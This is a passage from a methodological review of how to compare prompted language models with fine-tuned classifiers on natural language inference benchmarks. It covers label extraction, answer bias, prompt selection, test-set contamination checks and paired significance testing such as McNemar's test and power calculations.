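The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and have a program find the label in it. This works with any model, including one that reasons first, but some replies won't contain a usable label. Kim and colleagues asked for a reply in JSON, a standard data format, with a single field for the label. They recorded badly formatted replies separately and counted a reply with no recognisable label as wrong. Excluding replies with no label could inflate a model's accuracy if they came mostly on harder pairs.

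When Llama 2 put its answers in unpredictable places, Wang and colleagues had the model extract them from its own replies. On the similarity task, it sometimes changed a 4.5 to a 4 or returned a score that appeared nowhere in the reply. Extracting answers with fixed rules was more accurate whenever the replies followed the requested format.

Scoring the label words by probability, with the summed log-probability $L(y \mid X)$ given earlier, always produces an answer. It requires access to the model's probabilities, which some providers withhold. It also makes the choice of label names matter. Dikaios and colleagues turn the sums into probabilities:

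$$P(y \mid X) = \frac{e^{L(y \mid X)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{L(y' \mid X)}}$$

This step can't change which label scores highest, because the denominator is the same for every label, although they present it as a way to make labels of different lengths comparable. The score for a label such as "not entailment" is still a product of one probability for each of its word pieces, which penalizes longer labels. The penalty is small if the later pieces are nearly certain once the first has appeared, but it is better to choose short names of similar length. These can differ from the dataset's own names. For RTE, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used "yes" and "no".

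With option letters, the prompt lists the labels as A, B and C, and the program compares the model's probabilities for the three letters. The letters are equally long, but the model has to match each one to its label, which may be why Madaan and colleagues' models did so poorly without examples.

### Answer bias and centred accuracy

Answer bias is a model's tendency to give one label regardless of the input. Centred accuracy removes this preference if it is constant. Let $s_{ik}$ be the model's score for label $k$ on item $i$, for example its log-probability. The program subtracts each label's average score over all $N$ items before it picks the highest:

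$$\hat{y}_i = \arg\max_k \left( s_{ik} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_{jk} \right)$$

This invented example has three items and a model biased towards "neutral". E, N and C stand for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

| Item | Correct label | Raw scores E / N / C | Raw answer | Centred scores E / N / C | Centred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E | −1.2 / −0.8 / −3.0 | N | 1.4 / −0.2 / −0.6 | E |
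| 2 | N | −3.0 / −0.2 / −3.2 | N | −0.4 / 0.4 / −0.8 | N |
| 3 | C | −3.6 / −0.8 / −1.0 | N | −1.0 / −0.2 / 1.4 | C |

The average scores are −2.6 for entailment, −0.6 for neutral and −2.4 for contradiction. The raw answers are all "neutral", so only one of the three is correct. Subtracting each label's average from its scores makes all three answers correct, without using the correct labels.

The correction can be large in practice. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted the nouns from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items, up from 52% on the intact pairs. They measured the damage by the share of above-chance performance that the model kept:

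$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{altered}} - c}{s_{\text{intact}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is accuracy on the altered or intact pairs and $c$ is chance, which is one third for MNLI. DeepSeek's loss was 78% by raw accuracy and 51% by centred accuracy, so about a third of the apparent loss was only a shift towards one label.

Centring needs a batch of items to average over, so a developer who classifies pairs one at a time has to take the averages from earlier text. It also assumes that the labels are about equally common. On WANLI's test set, where 48% of the pairs are neutral, it would remove some of a justified preference for "neutral". It can't be used with models such as Grok 4.7 that return only text, because it needs a score for every label. A fine-tuned classifier has already learned its dataset's label balance from the training pairs, so the fairest report gives the language model's raw and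 centred accuracy side by side.

### Choosing a prompt without the test set

All these choices multiply into dozens of possible set-ups, and it is tempting to run them all on the test set and report the best. The best score is then too high, because it is partly the best luck. Suppose nine prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 500 items. Each measured score has a standard error of

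$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. If the nine errors were independent, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the truth, at 82.7%. The prompts answer the same items, so their errors overlap and the real inflation is smaller. On the 9,815 pairs of MNLI's development set it would be at most about 0.6 points.

Choosing a set-up by its test-set score also uses labels that a zero-shot system isn't supposed to have, and a larger test set doesn't reduce this problem. Dikaios and colleagues tried nine set-ups per model on MNLI and reported the one with the best macro-F1 on the evaluation data.

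| Model | No examples | Best of nine set-ups | Which set-up was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 | 0.809 | 15 examples |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.508 | 0.806 | 15 examples |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 | 0.718 | 10 examples |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.686 | one entailment example |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 | 0.454 | one entailment example |

Phi-4-mini's gain of 30 points is far too large to be due to chance. But with five examples or fewer it gave nearly every pair the same label, and a user without labelled data to test on might well have stopped adding examples at that point. Mikami and colleagues' few-shot results have a similar weakness, because they reused the prompt that had scored best on the same problems.

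The experimenter should therefore write the prompts in advance, choose among them using only development pairs, and count those pairs, along with any examples in the prompt, as labels the language model used. The classifier can then train on the same number of labels. A small development set makes the choice of prompt noisy. With 100 pairs and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about eight points, too wide to separate most prompts. The experimenter may end up with a slightly worse prompt, but the noise doesn't inflate the test score.

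After that, it is worth running every prompt on the test set and reporting the range of scores, with the chosen prompt marked, just as one reports the spread over the classifier's seeds. GPT-4o-mini's one-point lead over ELECTRA-small on MNLI, for instance, came from a single prompt, and another reasonable wording could have erased it.

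## Checking for leaked test items and giveaway words

A system can label a pair correctly without working out whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. It may have trained on the pair and its label, or the wording of the hypothesis may give the label away. Experimenters choose the labelled pairs used to fine-tune a classifier, so they can keep the test items out. Language models train on trillions of words that their developers rarely publish, so a leak is much harder to rule out. Giveaway words help any system that has learned them from labelled pairs, which probably includes some language models described as zero-shot.

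### What can leak into training data

*NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) classifies contamination by what the model was trained on. The worst case is a model trained on the test items with their labels, because its score on them is worthless. Sainz and colleagues say nobody should test BLOOM, an open multilingual model, on the NLI dataset XNLI, because a search of BLOOM's training text found too much contamination.

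Many models have also trained on the passages from which a benchmark took its premises. ANLI's first two rounds use Wikipedia, which is in nearly every language model's training data. The passages don't contain the hypotheses or labels, so this exposure should matter much less than exposure to the test items. Training on the annotation guidelines is also a mild form of leakage, because they give a model more information about the label convention than the prompt does.

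A language model may instead have trained on the benchmark's labeled training pairs. These don't reveal the test answers, and the classifier trains on them too, so the comparison can still be fair. But the language model has then learned the dataset's patterns from examples, so its score no longer counts as zero-shot or few-shot.

Companies may also retrain commercial models on what users send them, which can include researchers' test items.

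### "Zero-shot" models that trained on NLI pairs

NLI training pairs most often reach large language models through FLAN. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 labelled datasets, including SNLI, MNLI, RTE and ANLI, as instructions, with ten templates for each. They then fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on these instructions so that it would learn to follow instructions for tasks it hadn't seen.

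Wei and colleagues defined "unseen" strictly. For the NLI tests, they trained a separate version of the model without any NLI datasets, and left out the paraphrase datasets because these were too similar to NLI. Later developers used the dataset collection as ordinary training data. *The Flan Collection* (2023), the enlarged version, includes NLI among its "held-in" tasks, which the models train on.

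The documentation of several open models lists FLAN as training data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) and *Olmo 3* (2025) describe the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, which trained on FLAN in "mid-training", a short stage on selected text after the main pre-training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the later fine-tuning mix for OLMo 3 Instruct. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) lists the mix used for the institute's Tülu 3 models, which it built from Llama 3.1 and described in *Tulu 3* (2024).

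| Models | Stage with FLAN | Amount of FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base, 7 billion weights | mid-training | 16.6% of 50 billion tokens |
| OLMo 3 base, 7 and 32 billion | mid-training | 5% of 100 billion tokens |
| OLMo 3 Instruct | fine-tuning, on top of the base model's share | 89,981 of about 2.1 million examples |
| Tülu 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion | fine-tuning | part of a mix of 939,344 examples |

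The OLMo developers filtered FLAN only against their own evaluation suite. For OLMo 2, they removed any FLAN document that shared at least 10% of its word sequences with an item in the suite, and OLMo 3 reused the result. The benchmarks in OLMo 2's main results test knowledge, reading comprehension, mathematics and reasoning. None is an NLI dataset, so NLI pairs would have passed the filter. This gap is common. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, scanned their training data for 208 benchmarks but removed the matches for only the 18 on which they report scores. Filtering this way would usually miss NLI items, because few developers report NLI scores.

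OLMo 3's MNLI scores of 88.8% and 89.3%, listed in the earlier results table as scores without fine-tuning, are therefore probably not zero-shot. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used base models that had already been through mid-training. The comparison with RoBERTa-base still holds, since RoBERTa-base also trained on MNLI pairs, but it doesn't show that an instruction alone is enough to match a classifier. FLAN may also explain why these base models did well without examples when the Llama base models tested by Madaan and colleagues did not.

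That leaves Qwen3.8-27B, with 88.9%, as the main evidence that a prompted model can match RoBERTa-base on MNLI. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside the company can say whether the model was trained on NLI pairs. All these scores can accurately be described as using "no labelled pairs in the prompt".

### Searching the training text

When a corpus is public, the most direct check is to search it for the test items. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text that can count any string within seconds. To check a test item, their program takes every 50-character string $s$ that starts at a word and computes the share that occurs in the corpus:

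$$\eta = \frac{\text{number of strings } s \text{ found at least once}}{\text{number of strings } s}$$

An item is "clean" if $\eta$ is below 20%, "suspicious" if it is at least 20% but below 80%, and "dirty" if it is 80% or more. If an item has 30 such strings and 24 of them occur somewhere, $\eta$ is 80% and the item is dirty.

Xu and colleagues also had a language model sort the dirty items by what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, the web corpus that supplied about 95% of OLMo 2's pre-training text, 83% of the dirty items appeared with their answers in the benchmark's own format. Another 11% appeared without an answer, and 1% were coincidences. None of the 24 benchmarks they checked is an NLI dataset.

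An exact search misses copies with small changes, so some developers add a second step. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) first looked for shared sequences of eight tokens, then turned the texts into vectors and retrieved training passages close in meaning to each test item.

Searching a training corpus for NLI test items raises two further problems. Premises often come from public text, so a match may show only that the corpus contains the source. Hypotheses are short, and a sentence such as "The man is asleep" is likely to appear in any large corpus by chance. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore counted a hypothesis as found only if the match was at least 13 words long. Of their 2,000 sampled MNLI hypotheses, 1,552 were too short to check. They found 18 of the remaining 448.

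The OLMo 3 developers had a related problem with DROP, a benchmark of short questions about passages. Their tool processed it incorrectly until they matched the question, answer and passage separately. The same approach suits NLI, because finding a hypothesis and its premise in one document would be much stronger evidence of a leak than finding the premise alone.

A search also has to cover the data the model trained on. No index of OLMo 3's data was available, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the OLMo 2 pre-training mix. That mix doesn't include FLAN, which came in later, at mid-training. Their search therefore couldn't have found the labelled NLI pairs that OLMo 3 most likely trained on.

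### Testing the model's behaviour

Without access to the training data, an experimenter can only look for signs of memorisation in the model's behaviour. One method hides a word of each test item and has the model restore it. Qwen3.8-27B restored 56% of the hidden words in MNLI, but many of those words also occurred in the other sentence of the pair, where the model could copy them. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid only words that occurred nowhere else in the item, the rate fell to 29%. It was 27% to 34% on the three ANLI rounds and 32% on RTE, so no dataset stood out. Even these lower rates are hard to interpret without a comparison set that the model can't have seen, because a good language model can guess many words from context.

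Another method, called Min-K%++, looks at the words that the model finds most surprising. For each token $x_t$, it compares the log-probability with what is normal at that position:

$$z_t = \frac{\log p(x_t) - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability under the model's own predictions for the next token. The item's score is the average of its lowest $z_t$ values. A text that the model has seen should contain few tokens with very low $z_t$, so a higher score suggests exposure. OLMo 3 32B gave ANLI rounds one and two scores of −1.07 and −1.03, compared with −1.88 for MNLI. Both rounds use Wikipedia passages, so the method seems to have detected exposure to the passages rather than to the benchmark.

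Sainz and colleagues suggest prompting a model with several consecutive benchmark items and checking whether it produces the next one word for word. An exact match is strong evidence of a leak, but the lack of one isn't evidence against a leak, since a model may learn from an item without being able to reproduce it.

### Comparing scores on overlapping and clean items

None of these checks shows whether a leak raised the score. For that, the experimenter can compare accuracy on the whole test set with accuracy on the items that look clean:

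$$\text{estimated gain} = s_{\text{all}} - s_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose a search flags 200 of 1,000 items, and the model gets 90% of those right and 80% of the others. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so the estimated gain from contamination is 2 points.

Madaan and colleagues checked five NLI datasets for leaked test items. They trained two models with the Llama 3 design, one with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion, on 2 trillion tokens, so they knew exactly what was in the training text. Each test item's contamination score was the share of its tokens that belonged to an eight-token sequence also found in that text. They tried a range of cut-offs for calling an item contaminated and found almost no gain in accuracy from contamination at any of them. On MNLI and SNLI, low cut-offs flagged much of the dataset, but accuracy on the remaining items was about the same. They suspect that the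 premises caused most of the matches.

ANLI was the only exception. Nearly every item had at least one match, and the estimated gain jumped at the strictest cut-off. Madaan and colleagues attribute the jump to the small number of clean items left, which made the estimate erratic. With 50 clean items, for example, the margin of error would be about 14 points.

This is the best direct evidence that leaked text doesn't inflate NLI scores, but it is limited. The smaller model never rose above chance on MNLI, SNLI or HANS, so the evidence for those datasets comes from the larger model alone. Neither model had any instruction training, so the result doesn't cover labelled pairs from collections like FLAN. It also doesn't cover commercial models, whose training text may contain far more copies of the benchmarks than these models' did.

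### Deleting the nouns

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for memorisation by damaging the test items. In one version they deleted every noun, so "Maria took the 8:15 train to work this morning" becomes "took the 8:15 to this", and "Maria stayed in bed until noon" becomes "stayed in until". People find many such pairs difficult or impossible to label. A system that still labels them correctly may have recognised the item or may be using clues in the remaining words.

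They measured the result with $R$, the share of above-chance performance that a system keeps. RoBERTa-base scored 87.8% on the intact MNLI pairs and 72.8% without nouns, so

$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{72.8 - 33.3}{87.8 - 33.3} \approx 72$$

| System | MNLI, share kept without nouns (%) | ANLI, share kept without nouns (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base for MNLI, large for ANLI) | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
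| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, which reasons first | 43 | 38 |

The systems that answer directly keep 36% to 72% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. The differences between models on ANLI mean little, because some of the models were not far above chance on the intact pairs. OLMo 3 7B scored 51.4% on those pairs, so its 14% amounts to two or three points of accuracy. The gap between the two datasets is much too large to be noise. Only Grok 4.7 lacks a wide gap, but it answered just 400 items per task.

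If memory of the text explained the results, damage should have affected ANLI results less than MNLI results, because the search found the premises of 72% of ANLI's round-one items, 71% of its round-two items and 34% of its round-three items, compared with 21% for MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also compared items with and without a match across four open models, four test sets and five kinds of damage. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 7 of the 80 comparisons, and the differences went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four.

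So having the source passage in its training text doesn't seem to protect a model against damaged items. The comparison can't show whether models memorised labelled items, because it depends almost entirely on premises. Two of the four models, Qwen3.8 and Muse Glimmer, also come from other companies, and their training text may differ from the OLMo 2 mix that the search covered.

### The hypothesis-only baseline

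RoBERTa-base can't have memorised MNLI's test items with their labels, yet it keeps more of its performance than any large language model when part of the text is removed. It must have learned from the training pairs which of the remaining words go with which label.

A hypothesis-only baseline measures how much such words reveal. The experimenter trains and tests a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a simple model whose only inputs were single words and pairs of adjacent words. It scored 54.3% on MNLI and 42% to 43% on the ANLI rounds, where chance is 33.3%. On RTE it scored 47.7%, slightly below chance for that dataset.

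These figures are lower bounds, because a stronger classifier finds more clues. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a word-counting model scored 64% on SNLI and a fine-tuned BERT scored 72%. SNLI hypotheses containing "Nobody" are contradictions 93% of the time, those containing "sleeping" are contradictions 84% of the time, and those containing "vacation" are neutral 94% of the time.

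A high baseline doesn't prove that a given system uses the clues. To test this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis called an MNLI item "easy" if the hypothesis-only classifier got it right and "hard" if it didn't. When they removed the nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When they kept only the nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", it lost slightly more on the easy items. Both OLMo 3 models and Qwen3.8 had this pattern. The other language models had it only in part or not at all, and when the nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items than on the hard ones.

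FLAN could explain why the OLMo 3 models had the clearest pattern. Based on its retention figures, OLMo 3 32B scores about 56% on MNLI without the premise, close to the 54.3% of a classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses. A model trained on thousands of labelled MNLI pairs could have learned the same giveaway words. Nobody has tested this, but scoring an OLMo 3 checkpoint from before mid-training would.

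A language model may also do well without the premise because it learned the relevant facts in training. BioASQ pairs yes-or-no questions about biomedicine with evidence passages. A classifier given only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, but five language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passages. Running the language model without the premise is therefore also worthwhile for NLI on specialist text. If it still does well, the test partly measures its knowledge of the field.

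### The 368 new items

To rule out memorised answers, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built a test set that no model could have seen. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026 and dropped any sentence that shared 13 consecutive words with the OLMo 2 pre-training mix. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not among the models under test, wrote the hypotheses in two styles. For the MNLI style, they followed MNLI's instructions, with MNLI training pairs as examples. For the cue-free style, the instructions ruled out the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label. The final set has 168 MNLI-style items, 148 cue-free items and 52 pairs made from the first and current versions of new Wikipedia articles.

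| | MNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the eight language models (%) | 98.2 to 100 | 93.2 to 98.0 |
| Share kept without nouns (%) | 50 to 75 | 37 to 57 |
| Share kept with only nouns and verbs, seven models (%) | 42 to 59 | 62 to 74 |
| Accuracy of the hypothesis-only classifier (%) | 65.5 | 41.9 |

With nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the MNLI-style items than on the cue-free ones. With only nouns and verbs left, all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free items. The models can't have memorised these items, so this is good evidence that clues in the wording can produce MNLI's pattern without any leak.

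The size of the effect is less certain. The MNLI-style items contain stronger giveaways than MNLI itself, since the hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on them and 54.3% on MNLI. This is a known problem with hypotheses written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, and a BERT that saw only the resulting hypotheses scored 86% to 96%, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly for contradictions. The cue-free hypotheses are also longer, so clues aren't the only difference between the two styles.

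The high accuracy is even weaker evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis kept only items on which every label matched the intended one and which no volunteer had flagged. Labels matched on 85.6% of the generated pairs that volunteers labelled, so about one pair in seven dropped out, presumably the hardest to judge. On every remaining item, a person agreed with GPT-5.5 or Llama 4, and other language models are likely to label such items the same way. Most items had a single annotator, none of the 14 volunteers was a native English speaker, and the median time per item was 21 seconds.

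The filtering may also explain why Grok 4.7 scored 98.2% on the new MNLI-style items but 71.8% on MNLI. The new set leaves out disputed pairs, which MNLI keeps, and its annotators followed an explicit rule that an entailed hypothesis must be true if the premise is. MNLI's labels follow a convention that the prompt doesn't describe.

The new items don't show whether language models or classifiers are better, because the paper didn't test a fine-tuned NLI classifier on them. Its main table of new items covers only the eight language models, and the appendices add only the hypothesis-only classifier. A DeBERTa trained on MNLI would have taken very little compute to run, and it might also have scored above 95% on items this clear, particularly the ones in MNLI's style.

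### Building a test set for both systems

A new test set for a comparison needs some changes to this design.

1. Take the premises from text published after the latest training cut-off of any model in the comparison. Keep them short enough for the classifier to read in full, and search whatever training data are public for copies.
2. Use each hypothesis three times, with one premise that entails it, one that leaves it open and one that contradicts it. "Maria travelled by rail" could go with "Maria took the train to work", "Maria went to work" and "Maria drove to work". A system that sees only the hypothesis must give all three the same label, so it scores exactly 33.3%. The edited premises may contain clues of their own, so a premise-only classifier should take the test too.
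3. Have people write the hypotheses if possible. If a language model writes them, it should come from a developer with no model in the comparison, and people should rewrite the phrases it repeats.
4. Give the annotators and the language model the same written label definitions. If the classifier trained on MNLI, the definitions should follow MNLI's instructions, or the classifier will lose points for a convention that nobody taught it.
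5. Collect at least five labels per item from people who see neither the intended label nor any system's answer. At 21 seconds each, five labels for 1,000 items take about 29 hours. Keep the disputed items and report accuracy with and without them.
6. Set up both systems as for any other unfamiliar text, with no labelled pairs from the new set.
7. Run the commercial models last and within a few days of each other, with data retention switched off where the provider allows it. After that, the items are no longer certain to be unseen.

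Both systems should also be tested on an older benchmark, because comparing their scores on the old and new sets can help detect a leak. Suppose the language model falls from 89% on MNLI to 80% on the new set, while the classifier falls from 88% to 84%. The classifier never trained on MNLI's test items, so its 4-point loss comes from harder or less familiar text. The language model's extra 5-point loss could be the effect of a leak. Equal losses could also point to a leak. The classifier loses the advantage of having trained on text from the same source as the test, so without a leak the language model should have lost less.

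## Scoring the comparison and testing the difference

In this section's invented example, a classifier fine-tuned on a benchmark and a zero-shot language model answer the same 2,000 test items, each with three possible labels. The classifier gets 1,780 right (89.0%) and the language model 1,740 (87.0%).

| | Language model right | Language model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 1,630 | 150 |
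| Classifier wrong | 110 | 110 |

To keep the example simple, the two systems give the same wrong answer on each of the 110 items that both get wrong. In a real test, they would sometimes give different wrong answers on the same item.

### The gap and its interval

Only the 260 items that one system got right and the other got wrong affect the gap. With $b$ wins for the classifier, $c$ wins for the language model and $n$ items, the gap is

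$$\hat\delta = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{150-110}{2000} = 0.020,$$

or 2.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test items as a random draw from all the items that could have been in the test, and calculates the standard error from the item-by-item differences between the systems. For right-or-wrong scores this comes to

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{259.2}}{2000} = 0.00805.$$

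The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.4 to 3.6 points.

A reader who had only the two accuracies would have to treat them as coming from separate sets of items. The standard error would then be 1.03 points and the interval −0.01 to 4.01, which just includes zero. The paired interval is narrower because the two systems tend to answer the same items correctly. Readers can calculate only the wider interval when the scores come from different papers, as in part of Dikaios and colleagues' comparison of small language models with encoders on MNLI. If each system's answer to every item were published, readers could calculate the paired interval.

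Macro-F1 isn't an average over items, so these formulas don't apply to it, but a paired bootstrap does. The bootstrap draws 2,000 items at random with replacement, keeps both systems' answers to each one, and recalculates the gap in macro-F1. After several thousand repeats, the middle 95% of the gaps gives the 95% confidence interval.

### McNemar's test

If the two systems were equally accurate, the 260 items should split about evenly, 130 to 130. McNemar's test measures how surprising the actual split is:

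$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{39^2}{260} = 5.85$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.016, meaning that two equally accurate systems would produce a split at least this uneven in about 16 tests out of 1,000. The $-1$ is a continuity correction, which makes the test slightly more conservative. With few differing items, an exact calculation from the binomial distribution is safer, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, switches to it when fewer than 25 items differ.

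The choice between versions of the test matters only in borderline cases. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that Gemma 7B led Llama 3 8B by 0.46 points on 10,042 items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage. The p-value was 0.049 from the uncorrected test and 0.054 from the exact one. Such a small difference in p-value doesn't justify calling the lead real under one version and absent under the other. The experimenter should choose the version before seeing the results.

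### Re-annotating the items that differ

The invented result assumes that the benchmark's labels are right. Checking all 2,000 at five judgements per item would take 10,000, but checking the gap between the systems takes far fewer. If both systems gave the same answer to an item, a new label makes both right or both wrong, so it can't change the gap. Only the 260 items with different answers need new labels, which would take 1,300 judgements. In a real test, any items that the systems got wrong in different ways would also need new labels.

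New annotators, who see neither the old label nor any system's answer, produce these results:

| | Old label stands | Label moves to the other system's answer | Label moves to neither answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 items only the classifier got right | 90 | 45 | 15 |
| 110 items only the language model got right | 95 | 10 | 5 |

Now only the classifier is right on $90 + 10 = 100$ items, and only the language model is right on $95 + 45 = 140$. The language model leads by 2.0 points, with an interval of 0.5 to 3.5. McNemar's test gives $39^2/240 = 6.34$ and a p-value of about 0.012.

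The same answers to the same items can give either system a significant lead, depending on which labels are used to score them. McNemar's test accounts for chance in which items were sampled, but it assumes every label is correct. Changing a label from the leading system's answer to the other's cuts the lead by two items, so 20 such changes, or 1% of the test set, would erase a 40-item lead. The ChaosNLI re-annotation changed the majority label for about 5% of the full MNLI development set.

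The new labels went against the classifier more often, 45 times to 10, as expected if the classifier had learned the first annotators' habits.

The result shows only that the language model agrees better with the new annotators on these items, not that it is better at inference in general. A developer whose application follows the benchmark's original convention should still prefer the classifier. The new labels can also be wrong, and many of the items on which two good systems disagree probably have no single right answer. It would help to recalculate the gap using only the items on which at least four of five annotators agreed. The experimenter also shouldn't quote new accuracies, because nobody rechecked the other 1,740 items, on some of which both systems may have made the same mistake.

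### Seeds, prompts and repeated requests

The interval of 0.4 to 3.6 points applies to one trained classifier and one prompt. Christou and Tsoumakas say so about their relation extraction results. Their intervals reflect only the sampling of test items, and they don't claim that their closest results would survive retraining with a different seed. A rough total adds the other sources:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{total}} \approx \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{items}}^2 + \frac{s_{\text{seed}}^2}{R} + \frac{s_{\text{prompt}}^2}{Q}}$$

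Here $s_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's score over $R$ training runs, and $s_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation of the language model's score over $Q$ prompts. If these are 0.7 points and 1 point, the total standard error with one run and one prompt is 1.46 points, and the interval widens to −0.9 to 4.9. With five runs and four prompts, the interval is about 0.0 to 4.0. The formula slightly overstates the total, because the first term already includes some of the variation between runs.

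The 1-point figure for prompts comes from Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026). *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* compared prompted models with fine-tuned encoders on ten sets of social media posts, using four prompts per prompted model and three training runs per encoder. Scores may vary more across prompts on NLI, as they did for some of the small models tested on SNLI.

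Commercial models add further variation. When Šuppa and Kopčan repeated some of their requests to Jev unchanged, 173 of the 6,324 answers changed label, nearly all of them given with low confidence. At that rate, about 55 of the 2,000 answers would change on a second run. Most of these changes would cancel out, so the score would typically shift by at most 0.4 points. A provider can also replace the model behind a name or route requests to different servers. Saving every reply lets others check the result, but doesn't make it exactly repeatable.

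For models that answer with some randomness, Miller recommends asking each question several times and averaging its scores. In an example where question difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, just to get steadier scores, because that changes the system being tested.

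### Items that share a premise

SNLI has three hypotheses for each caption, so a system that misreads a caption may get all three items wrong. The formulas above treat every item as independent, which makes the interval too narrow. The number of items needed grows by a factor called the design effect,

$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\,r,$$

where $m$ is the group size and $r$ is the correlation, within a group, of the item-by-item difference between the systems. With groups of three and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.2, and the invented interval widens to about 0.3 to 3.7.

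Ignoring how questions are grouped causes larger errors when the groups are large. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, was three times as large after accounting for the groups. In Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 14 subjects, it seemed to take only 432 questions to tell one pair of models apart, but the estimate rose to 13,621 after grouping by subject because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. NLI test sets with several genres could have the same problem.

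### Several benchmarks at once

At the usual threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty between equally good systems comes out significant by chance. Over 20 independent tests, the probability of at least one such false positive is 64%. Holm's correction guards against this. The experimenter sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. If the invented comparison had been one of four, each on a different benchmark, and its p-value of 0.016 had been the smallest, it would have been above the threshold of 0.0125, and none of the four results would count as significant.

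Šuppa and Kopčan used Holm's correction for their 46 test sets. By score alone, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12. After the correction, it was significantly better on 8 and significantly worse on 30, and the other 8 were inconclusive.

### How many items a test needs

The number of items needed depends on the size of the gap and on how often the two systems differ. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the 0.05 threshold, the experimenter needs about

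$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

items, where $d$ is the share of items that exactly one system gets right. In the invented comparison, $d$ is 13%.

| Share of items only one system gets right | Items for a 1-point gap | Items for a 2-point gap | Items for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4,700 | 1,170 | 180 |
| 13% | 10,200 | 2,540 | 400 |
| 16% | 12,550 | 3,130 | 490 |

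Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of items needed to detect it. The invented test was slightly too small to reliably detect a gap of the size it showed. If the true gap were 2 points, a test with 2,000 items, like this one, would detect it about 70% of the time.

The 6% row is typical of two strong encoders. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) used the answers of ten leading GLUE systems to estimate that MNLI's matched test set could detect gaps of 0.67 points, which corresponds to a $d$ of about 6%. A classifier and a prompted language model probably differ more often. A reader can estimate $d$ from a published gap and its McNemar p-value. In *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, ELECTRA-small led GPT-4o-mini by 115 of the 9,842 original SNLI items, with a p-value of 0.0036. This corresponds to a test statistic of 8.47, so the two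 models differed on about $114^2/8.47 \approx 1{,}530$ items, a $d$ of 16%.

If exactly one of the two models is right on 16% of items, a test on MNLI's 9,815 matched development items can detect gaps as small as about 1.1 points, but a test on RTE's 277 development items can detect only gaps of about 6.6 points or more. Standard power calculators can also mislead. Kotawala shows that applying the obvious correction for pairing to the output of three common ones gives about half the required number of items, for example 515 instead of 1,028.

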